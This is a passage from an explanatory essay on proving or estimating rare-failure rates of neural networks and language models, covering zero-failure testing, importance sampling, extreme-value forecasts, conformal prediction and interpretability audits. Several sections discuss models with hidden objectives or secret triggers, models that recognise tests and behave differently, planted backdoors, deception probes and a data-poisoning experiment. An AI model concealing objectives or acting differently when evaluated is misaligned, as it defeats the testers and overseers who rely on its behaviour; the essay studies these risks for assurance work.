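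Other results cast doubt on the assumption even for ordinary networks. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of network emphasise simple and very complex interactions and neglect those in between. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, training them further on a narrower set of examples. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many complex interactions and kept mostly simple ones. Many new complex interactions then appeared with more training. Zhang and colleagues regard these as noise because their positive and negative effects largely cancel. But effects that cancel on the tested prompts may not cancel on others. A measurement made before further training may also not hold after it.

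Changing only the formatting of a question can also change the interactions. Qin and colleagues gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

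They scored each model by the average relative change in its strong interactions, from 0 (no change) to 2 (the largest possible change). The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score is what a model would get if every strong interaction grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the strong interactions reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with worked examples had lower scores, mainly because their simple interactions were more stable, but their complex interactions remained unstable.

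Part of that instability may come from how interactions are calculated. Calculating the interaction of ten words involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If a change of format shifted each output by a small, independent random amount, the two-word interactions would typically move by 2 times that amount and the ten-word interactions by 32 times. An interaction can therefore be unstable even when the model's answer is reliable. But a surrogate built from these interactions describes the model's behaviour in only one format, so engineers would need to check it again in every other format that users might choose.

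The answers themselves can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyses 132,000 prompt variations and finds that such changes can cause large swings in performance. Automatically rewriting the prompts with technical terms and explicit instructions reduced the variance by 40.7%. This makes typical performance more predictable but doesn't limit how badly a model can perform on the worst prompt.

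### What text adds

Text makes each of these problems harder because its inputs are discrete, depend on one another and vary in number.

A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, but a word such as "not" can't, so methods based on slopes need to treat a language model as a function of something continuous. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) does this to approximate the effect of rewording a prompt from the model's slope. But the model receives only actual words, and the change from one word to another may be too large for the approximation to be accurate.

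Checking the neighbouring texts one by one is not practical either. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt has about 50 million neighbours that differ in one token and about 10¹⁵ that differ in two. Many of these changes also alter the meaning, so a guarantee that the answer never changes would be undesirable. If a user adds "not" to a question, the answer should usually be different.

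The words in a sentence also depend strongly on each other. Drawing them independently produces gibberish, but keeping them realistic undermines the Sobol indices. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) explains that when inputs are dependent, an interaction can contribute negatively to an index, which makes the index's meaning unclear. Masking words avoids drawing new ones, but it leaves gaps that real prompts rarely contain.

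The varying length of prompts is a more basic problem, because the Sobol decomposition requires a fixed list of d inputs. The seventh word might be "not" in one prompt and "Tuesday" in the next, so a Sobol index for the seventh word has no useful meaning across prompts. Inserting one word at the beginning also moves all the others by one place.

Engineers could instead describe every prompt by a fixed list of features, such as its language, topic, length and tone. These are few enough to analyse and closer to the terms people use to define an operating domain. But each combination of features covers an enormous number of texts. If a phrase triggers a failure, it may appear in so few of them that the indices for these features barely change.

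## Can testing bound the rate of rare failures?

The accuracy of random testing does not depend on the number of inputs, so the method works as well for a chatbot whose prompts vary in length as for a network with five inputs. However, supporting a claim about very rare failures takes many test cases.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a model's failure probability is above ε. The chance that it passes n independent tests is then less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If n is large enough to bring this down to α, a clean record supports the claim that the failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1−α. The number of tests required is

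n ≥ ln(1/α) / ε.

The imaginary brake was allowed to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 5,000. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss, and 99% confidence takes about 23,000. If the network misses one pedestrian during the tests, 95% confidence takes about 23,700 encounters.

For a rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula gives 4.6 billion tests. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second could run them in 53 days. Collecting 4.6 billion independent street scenes and locating the pedestrians in each would be harder. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because a network that misses somebody in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next.

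Hoeffding's inequality, a more general tool, is much worse for this purpose. It applies to any results that lie between 0 and 1, and limits the chance that their average understates the true mean by t or more to exp(−2nt²). To rule out a failure rate above ε after a clean record, testers set t = ε and need

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2ε²).

For a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests, which would take 73 million years at 1,000 images a second. It requires so many because it allows for results that vary as much as coin flips, whereas the results of a model that almost never fails hardly vary.

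Nuclear engineers use the zero-failure calculation in licensing. They run 59 simulations of a reactor losing its coolant, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and use the highest result as an upper limit on the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel. The chance that all 59 results fall below the temperature that one run in twenty would exceed on average is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The highest result is therefore a 95% limit with 95% confidence, however many uncertain inputs there are. Samuel Wilks published the underlying statistics in 1941.

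5% of outcomes may still exceed this limit. That is easier to accept for a reactor, because the simulation starts from an accident that is already very unlikely. But cars encounter pedestrians every day, and a brake that failed in 5% of those encounters would be unacceptable.

### What a clean record cannot establish

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot establish the reliability expected of critical aviation software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued that demonstrating rates near 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take an impractical amount of testing. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. If their failures were independent, two versions that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours. But demonstrating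 independence at that level would take as much testing as the original claim. Independence is also doubtful for two neural networks trained on the same photos, because they may fail on the same inputs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a system has run without failing. If that person initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of the system running for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Expecting much better odds requires strong evidence from outside the test.

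Engineers often have other evidence, and *conservative Bayesian inference* lets them use it without claiming to know more than they do. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out an early version in 2011. In a simple case, the assessor states only the probability θ that the system cannot fail in its operating domain. For the remaining probability, 1 − θ, the calculation assumes whichever failure rate is most dangerous.

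A system with failure probability p passes n tests with probability of about e^(−np). The chance that it passes them all and then fails the next is therefore about p × e^(−np), which is highest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.72. The overall chance of a clean record is at least θ. After a clean record, the chance of failure on the next trial is thus at most about

(1 − θ) / (θen).

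If θ is 90%, about 41 million clean trials bring this down to one in a billion. Someone who began by treating all failure probabilities as equally plausible would need about a billion trials. The reduction in trials is proportionally smaller for a claim about the rate itself. Reaching 99% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion takes about 2.4 billion trials, compared with 4.6 billion with the equal-plausibility starting point.

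The weak point is θ, the probability that the system cannot fail. For a small conventional program, a proof of correctness might justify a θ of 90%. A large image classifier usually makes mistakes on its own test photos, so its θ is practically zero.

Many learned components have a much easier target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. The pilots are also watching for the signs, so the safety assessment treats a missing warning as a minor failure and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. The learned component's share of this is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 1 in 5,000 flights, a rate that testing can feasibly check.

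The component gets 12 images of each sign. Suppose it needs at least 6 detections to confirm a sign, and the network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the component would overlook only about 1 sign in 20,000. If a dirty sign or bad light spoiled all 12 images together, it could overlook as many as 1 in 10. Testers cannot distinguish between these cases using separate images, so they need to test on the full sequence of images from each approach to a sign.

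### A certificate from queries

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning query results into a safety certificate. A regulator publicly sets the tolerance ε and the disturbances that the system must withstand, such as a given amount of glare. The developer then estimates an upper limit on the failure rate, and the system passes if that limit is at most ε. The regulator, rather than the company that wants to sell the product, therefore decides how much risk is acceptable. Anyone with black-box access can repeat the test after an update.

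The estimate comes from a statistical tool called RoMA, which works on one input at a time:

1. Make many randomly disturbed copies of the input, such as a street photo.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a standard transformation and check again.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score crosses the failure threshold.

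A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as photos of pedestrians. It averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

RoMA can give probabilities far smaller than one divided by the number of samples because the curve it fits extends beyond the data. Suppose the wrong answers' scores in 1,000 copies average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and failure starts at 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. If one copy in 10,000 in fact behaves quite differently and fails, there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 samples include no such copy. The scores would then look the same, and RoMA would still give one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures, in which case the method would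 certify an unsafe system.

As evidence of accuracy, they cite a difference of less than 1% from exact counts, and give small aviation networks as an example of models that exact counting can handle. The original experiments are in Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*. They found this agreement on six small artificial networks, where the largest gap was 1 percentage point. On all five aviation networks they tried, exact counting ran out of its 24 hours, so there was nothing to compare RoMA's figures with. (The solvers discussed earlier settle whether a property ever fails on such networks, which is easier than measuring how much of the input space fails.)

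The six networks also failed often, on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs. At those rates, counting the failures in 10,000 random runs would typically be accurate to within about half a percentage point, so the comparison hardly tests the extrapolation. RoMA understated the failure rate for four of the six networks, including the one that failed least, for which it gave 9.64% instead of the true 10.60%.

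Levy and colleagues then applied RoMA to two versions of a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the check for a bell curve even after rescaling. Even so, RoMA's estimates of the share of typing errors the models withstood, 94.44% and 93.94%, were within 0.17 percentage points of the 94.61% and 93.84% found by trying every possible single-letter error.

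An error of 0.17 percentage points is small when about 5% of inputs fail, but it is 1.7 million times a tolerance of one in a billion. Good average accuracy on common failures gives little reason to trust a fitted curve beyond the range of its data.

When the scores do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest checking every case, if there are few enough, or narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores do follow one. Narrowing can be legitimate if the certificate clearly lists the excluded disturbances, as they require. But these may be the ones that most need testing, such as typing errors, which users will still make.

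Their main example is an emergency brake with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They divide this tolerance among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. The example is a proof of concept, with no deployed system or measured failure rate. They say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result, which is the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ above. Even with a million photos, all scored perfectly, the margin of error at 99% confidence would be 0.15%. A sharper inequality could reduce the requirement to 4.6 billion photos, each with its own set of disturbed copies. Neither inequality covers errors in RoMA's fitted curves.

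The procedure also uses only photos that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance, so it leaves out cases where the network misses somebody in an undisturbed photo. A certificate for the brake would therefore also need an ordinary test of the miss rate. For a tolerance like Pai's 1 in 5,000, the division of labour between regulator and developer could work well by simply counting failures instead of using RoMA.

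### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* can estimate smaller probabilities by testing where failures are more frequent and then correcting for that choice. Testers draw inputs or outputs from an altered distribution q instead of the real one, p, and weight each failure by p/q, the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. The extra night-time tests for the brake were a simple example. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that p can produce.

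Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to language models, whose answers to a given prompt vary at random. They first showed why a single answer can mislead. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training and recorded the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
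|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. Suppose 10 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those 10 is 200 times as likely there as in the original model. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is then 10/500 × 1/200, or 1 in 10,000. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

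The method works well if the unsafe version often gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, 500 answers will probably not include it and the estimate will be too low. The comparison also used only 10,000 plain samples per request, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Each estimate covers only one request, and harmless-looking changes of wording moved the probability by several orders of magnitude.

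Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare failures without an altered model. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and copy the unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers look suspicious. The method might continue with 50 copies of the suspicious ones, which share a weight of 2%, and 50 of the others, which share 98%. Each suspicious copy then has a weight of 0.04%, so if 5 of them end up harmful, they add 0.2% to the estimated failure rate.

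Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however they group the answers. In their tests on several safety tasks, the method was more efficient than plain sampling. This advantage depends on the model's activations giving early signs of a harmful answer. A failure without warning signs, like the jump in the 36-input model, would be as hard to find as with plain sampling. Being correct on average also doesn't make an estimate an upper limit. If a method returns zero in 999 of 1,000 runs and a thousand times the true value in the other, it is correct on average but too low in 999 runs.

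### Estimating what nobody has observed

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods by using them to estimate how often random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code, make a small language model output a particular token next. They established the true rates with 4.3 billion runs and picked tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

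Two of their methods use importance sampling, guided by gradients that show which input tokens make the target more likely. Another, *activation extrapolation*, can estimate the failure rate even when no failures have been found. It records the activations just before the output for many inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

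Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. However, many estimates were exactly zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted all the results with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in a real assessment. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the rates.

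Parulekar and Liu added a method that moves towards failure in stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. It then multiplies the proportions that survived each stage to estimate the probability of failure. The method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations. Its estimates were more centred on the true value but also more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, it did better than extrapolation on two of the three models and about as well on the third. Extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Penalising underestimates more is usually right for a safety argument, because the most harmful mistake a tester can make is to estimate zero for a real danger.

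Searching for failures can also be hopeless in principle. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that code by treating the codes as random. Methods that use such reasoning could eventually matter for opaque models, but the experiments so far cover only single-token outputs of networks with at most four layers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

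*Extreme-value theory* offers another way to extrapolate. It uses the worst cases in a small test to estimate the worst cases in a larger deployment. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each test query produces a harmful output. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. For many kinds of distribution, plotting the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score gives a roughly straight line at the high end. They fit this line to the ten scores and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a larger deployment is likely to be.

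The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A 95% confidence upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time, so a safety argument would have to add a wide margin to these forecasts.

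The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test queries already fall on the straight part of the line. Both assumptions would fail if a secret phrase switched off the model's safety training and no test query came close to that phrase. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but popular chatbots handle billions of queries a day.

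### What conformal prediction averages over

*Conformal prediction*, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, uses data to choose a safety threshold instead of estimating the failure rate for a fixed one. Suppose engineers run the brake's network on 999 random pedestrians and set the brake to react to any detection score at or above the tenth lowest. If the next pedestrian comes from the same distribution, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The brake misses them only if their score is among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 1%.

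This proof doesn't assume a bell curve or require any knowledge of the network, and it holds even for small samples. Levy and Perl list it among the ways they might extend their framework to language models. But guaranteeing a lower miss rate takes more data. With 999 pedestrians, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 1,000, which means reacting to everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring pedestrian. Guaranteeing one in a billion would take almost a billion pedestrians. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit.

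The 1% is an average in two ways. Like any rate claim, it averages over pedestrians and can hide a small group whom the brake always misses. It also averages over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. With their particular sample of 999 pedestrians, there is about a 7% chance that the true miss rate is above 1.5%. Engineers can lower that chance by choosing a more cautious threshold. They can protect a particular group by setting a separate threshold from that group's data, which requires enough data for every group.

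### When use differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. If the two differ, but no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests. In winter, night-time encounters rose from 10% to 40% of the total, so c was 4. The brake's summer failure rate of 1 in 9,200 could therefore have risen to at most 1 in 2,300, and it rose to about 1 in 2,500. Engineers who expect such a change can prepare for it by running four times as many tests without a failure.

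No finite c covers snow if it never snowed during the tests, or the sticker if nobody had put it up by then. The calculation also fails if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

If engineers measure a separate failure rate for each situation, they can recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix of situations changes. *CUBICS* demonstrates this with a network that detects objects in dashboard-camera photos. The network found 65.3% of pedestrians across all conditions and 65.0% on clear days, but an estimated 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 had almost no effect on the overall figure, which came from 24,650 pedestrians.

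The framework starts each situation with the equivalent of one success and one failure, so its estimate for fog is 6/24, or 25%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 44%. Because there is so little data for fog, a pessimistic starting assumption lowers the estimate to 22% and an optimistic one raises it to 28%, while the estimate for clear days barely changes. In the most extreme case, the only truck in a foggy night scene went undetected, and the framework put the detection rate at 33%. That number comes mostly from the starting assumption and is mainly useful as a sign that engineers need more photos of trucks in fog.

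The system must also identify which situation it is in. If it assigns 80% probability to clear weather and 20% to fog, *CUBICS* counts a missed pedestrian as 0.8 of a failure in clear weather and 0.2 in fog. When the researchers deliberately filed results from clear days under fog, the estimate for fog improved although the network had not. A small amount of misfiled evidence was enough because there was little genuine evidence from fog to outweigh it.

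Dividing the operating domain more finely makes the estimates more relevant but multiplies the number of tests needed. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness and glare, create 1,024 situations. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 in each of them, at 99% confidence, takes about 24 million failure-free tests, compared with 23,000 for the domain as a whole. Failure rates can also differ within a situation because of conditions that nobody chose to record.

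Engineers can watch for unrecorded changes while the system is running. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles that read speed-limit signs. A monitor called SafeML measures how much the distribution of colours in incoming images would have to shift to match that of the training images. If the difference is too large, the vehicles stop relying on the sign reader and switch to a more cautious mode. Such a monitor can respond to fog that no tester anticipated, if the fog changes the statistics it measures. It would probably miss a sticker on a lamp post, because the colours of the street scene would barely change.

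## What does an explanation establish that a bound cannot?

Behavioural tests cannot reveal an objective that a model conceals from testers, just as a test drive cannot reveal a hidden trigger if the car never passes the sticker. Seth and Sankarapu base their case for looking inside AI models on this problem.

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let h be the probability, before any tests, that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose that a model without one always passes the tests, and that a model with one passes with probability q. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective is

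hq / (hq + 1 − h).

If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and such a model would always conceal it from testers, the probability stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. If the tests would catch half of all such models, a pass lowers the probability to about 5%. Passing is therefore some evidence that a model has no hidden objective when concealment is imperfect, but nobody knows how likely a new model with such an objective would be to pass. Cryptographers have also shown that someone can plant behaviour in some models so that no feasible number of queries would find it.

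A worst-case proof would avoid this problem, so the argument for explanations is strongest where nobody can provide such a proof, as with today's large language models.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu looked for this problem in 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They compared the access to a model that each one assumes with the access independent evaluators normally get, and called the shortfall the *audit gap*. They rated each one green if evaluators can already check its claims, amber if checking them would require special access arrangements, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale.

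Their table has three red entries, 16 amber, one part green and part amber, and one without a code, although they mention four red ones in the text. The red entries are a group of articles in the EU AI Act, California's SB-53, and SB-1047, the vetoed bill that preceded SB-53. The partly green entry is Singapore's AI Verify, which mostly covers properties that testers can measure, such as bias and robustness.

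The colours depend heavily on judgement. SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act both accept behavioural tests and documentation as evidence, yet one is coloured red and the other amber. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. Their individual examples are more persuasive than the totals. Under Article 14 of the Act, for instance, human overseers should "correctly interpret" a system's output, but the article sets no standard for how accurate the interpretation must be. A developer might satisfy that wording with a heat map of the words or pixels that influenced an answer, while revealing very little about how the model works.

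They do not think that interpretability, the study of models' internal computations, can close the gap yet. They propose a trial in which developers would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- a *linear probe*, which is a simple formula that predicts some property from the model's activations;
- *activation patching*, which replaces some activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes;
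- a comparison of the model before and after its safety training.

An independent evaluator would reproduce all three in a secure computing environment. However, the trial covers only claims the evaluator can check on a set of test cases, such as a claim that the model refuses to help build biological weapons. Nobody can check the absence of a hidden objective that way, so the trial would leave out the claim that most needs internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that developers could train a model to produce good probe results without making it safer.

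### How an explanation can shorten a proof

An explanation can also help engineers prove a bound. In the 36-input model, dividing the operating domain into 21 pieces turned a nearly useless bound into an exact one, but only because we knew which 20 inputs caused the jump. An engineer who found the responsible unit in the weights would know this too, without the roughly one million runs needed to hit the jump by chance.

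Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models answered correctly on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The researchers then worked out how the models did it. An attention layer determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and the layer copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

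The goal was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The longest proof runs the model on every input and requires no understanding of how it works. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases. For example, the attention layer averages the contributions of the four numbers in each input, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

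| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also consider many of the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, but its bound is looser, which is a serious weakness in a safety argument. The models fail on 0.08% of inputs, while the second proof proves only that they fail on at most 4.7%, and the third on at most about 30%.

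When the model compares only four numbers, a computer can run every input, so nobody needs the shorter proofs. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, but the work in the second proof would increase only about 25-fold, because it grows roughly with the square of how many numbers the model compares.

These proofs also don't require anyone to trust the explanation. Each calculation gives a valid lower bound on accuracy for any weights, so a wrong explanation produces a weak bound instead of a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, with better explanations giving tighter bounds and shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this in proofs that replace the real attention pattern with a simplified one. These proofs gave tighter bounds for models that were closer to the simplification, even when the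 proofs were equally long.

The main obstacle is the small part of the computation that the explanation leaves out, because a proof has to assume that these leftovers combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each step of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. Interval arithmetic has the same weakness in deep networks. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors do not build up, and suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical behaviour, which would give up the worst-case guarantee. Their models had only one layer and lacked several parts that ordinary language models have.

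### A proposal from physics

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to control the leftovers with *renormalisation*, a method for describing large physical systems without tracking every particle. Physicists average over the finest details, adjust the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still predicts the same measurements, and repeat. As the description gets coarser, some quantities matter more, and others matter less until physicists can ignore them.

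For a neural network, this would give a coarse description of what the network computes and a limit on the influence of everything the description leaves out. Greenspan and colleagues call the condition that makes this possible *separation of scales*, and they point to signs that networks already organise information this way. Image generators that work by removing noise form the overall composition before the textures. Tools that break a language model's activations into features may find a single "scientist" feature at a coarse setting and separate features for Einstein and Turing at a finer one.

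So far this is a research agenda, with the guarantees in the title as its goal. In physics, distance or energy provides a natural scale. For networks, Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including the amount of noise and the length of the text, and expect the right scale to combine some of them. They also acknowledge that the method may provide only diagnostics, not guarantees.

A further difficulty for safety arguments is that a detail with little effect on average can still matter in the worst case. In the 36-input model, the jump adds only about 0.0001 to the average output, so a description that kept only what matters on average would omit it. A worst-case guarantee would have to bound the effect of the omitted details on every input, including those an attacker chooses.

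### What probes and audits have found

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that evaluators do not commonly use interpretability to check for safety, and that nobody has shown it to be competitive with other evaluation methods. They found that monitoring a model's internal computations can be an efficient way to detect deception but is not yet robust or reliable. Experts disagree considerably about how promising interpretability is. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues are more optimistic overall. They believe that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. But they call the problem of showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism "largely unsolved", even when its weights are public.

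Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 experiment by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose linear probes flagged 95–99% of a language model's deceptive responses and 1% of its honest ones. Such probes could be very useful for choosing which responses a person should review. But if only 1 response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones, and a probe would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged responses would be deceptive. The test also covered only the kinds of deception that the researchers had set up, and a probe may miss others.

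Another cited study used a probe to track a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse a harmful request, and found that the tendency fell sharply just before the model began its answer. An evaluator who saw only the answer would not know that the model had been close to refusing.

The most direct evidence on hidden objectives comes from a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams of auditors tried to find an objective hidden in a language model. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did considerably better than a team without access to the data. This shows that better access helps, but it does not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

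Even a very good audit would leave some doubt. Suppose an audit catches 95% of models with hidden objectives and never flags a model without one. If the probability of a hidden objective was 10% beforehand, a clean audit reduces it to about 0.6%. That is much lower than the 10% that would remain after an uninformative test record, but still far above one in a billion. The auditors would also need good evidence that the detection rate is 95%. They could measure it on models with deliberately planted objectives, but an objective that arose by accident during training might be harder to find.

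Other results have been disappointing. *Sparse autoencoders*, which try to split a model's activations into many meaningful features, had seemed a promising way to explain whole models. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which they did worse than simple linear probes or random baselines. One of these studies describes a "coffee" feature that also responds to coffins. Seth and Sankarapu also describe Google DeepMind's shift from reverse-engineering whole models towards more practical goals, while Anthropic continues to publish work on auditing models from the inside. Orgad and colleagues add that prompting and further training often control a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do.

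Interpretability has been more successful when it only needs to find something useful. Orgad and colleagues mention researchers who used it to detect mislabelled training examples, and others who extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. If a method misses half of the mislabelled examples, correcting the other half still improves the model, but an auditor who misses a model's only hidden trigger reaches the wrong conclusion about it.

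### Can explanations have certificates of their own?

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) states the sticker problem as a theorem. A second model, f′, is made by adding W × v to the score of a model f, where W is a large number and v is an input that equals 0 throughout the certification data. For the brake, v could be 1 when the sticker is present and 0 otherwise. The two models give identical outputs on the certification data, so every statistic calculated from those outputs is also identical, including accuracy and the guarantees of conformal prediction. In use, v can equal 1, and then f′ can fail. In a numerical check, f was 82% accurate in use and f′ was 41% accurate.

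Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against such failures requires evidence about how it makes decisions. Their theorem is correct but establishes less than the title suggests, because it covers only statistics from the certification data. A tester who set v to 1 and ran both models would see the difference immediately. A worst-case bound that covered both values of v would also distinguish them, as would the oscillation of v, which is zero for f and large for f′. Shakhovska and colleagues nevertheless include certified robustness among the methods that their theorem rules out.

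The paper's explanation certificate measures how steeply the model's score changes with each input. A tester could estimate this with black-box access by changing each input slightly and running the model again. The theorem therefore shows the danger of untested inputs, but does not by itself show that an assessor must understand the mechanism. A direct test is enough to check one suspicious sticker, but there are far too many possible ten-word phrases to find a secret one by testing them all.

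The experiments also give mixed support to explanation certificates. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which messages from war-reporting Telegram channels people would forward widely. To simulate an attack, they then added a rare cue to some of the widely forwarded training messages. When 80% of those messages contained the cue, adding it to other messages raised the share the classifier predicted would be widely forwarded from 28% to 88%. The usual checks did not detect the attack. Conformal prediction still met its 90% target, and accuracy on validation messages rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made the task easier.

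The explanations did change. A measure of how far the influential words had moved from a reference profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and it correlated closely with the attacker's success. But the limit for this measure elsewhere in the paper is 0.20, so the poisoned classifier would have passed. Training on only 300 messages, with no attacker, raised the measure to 0.33.

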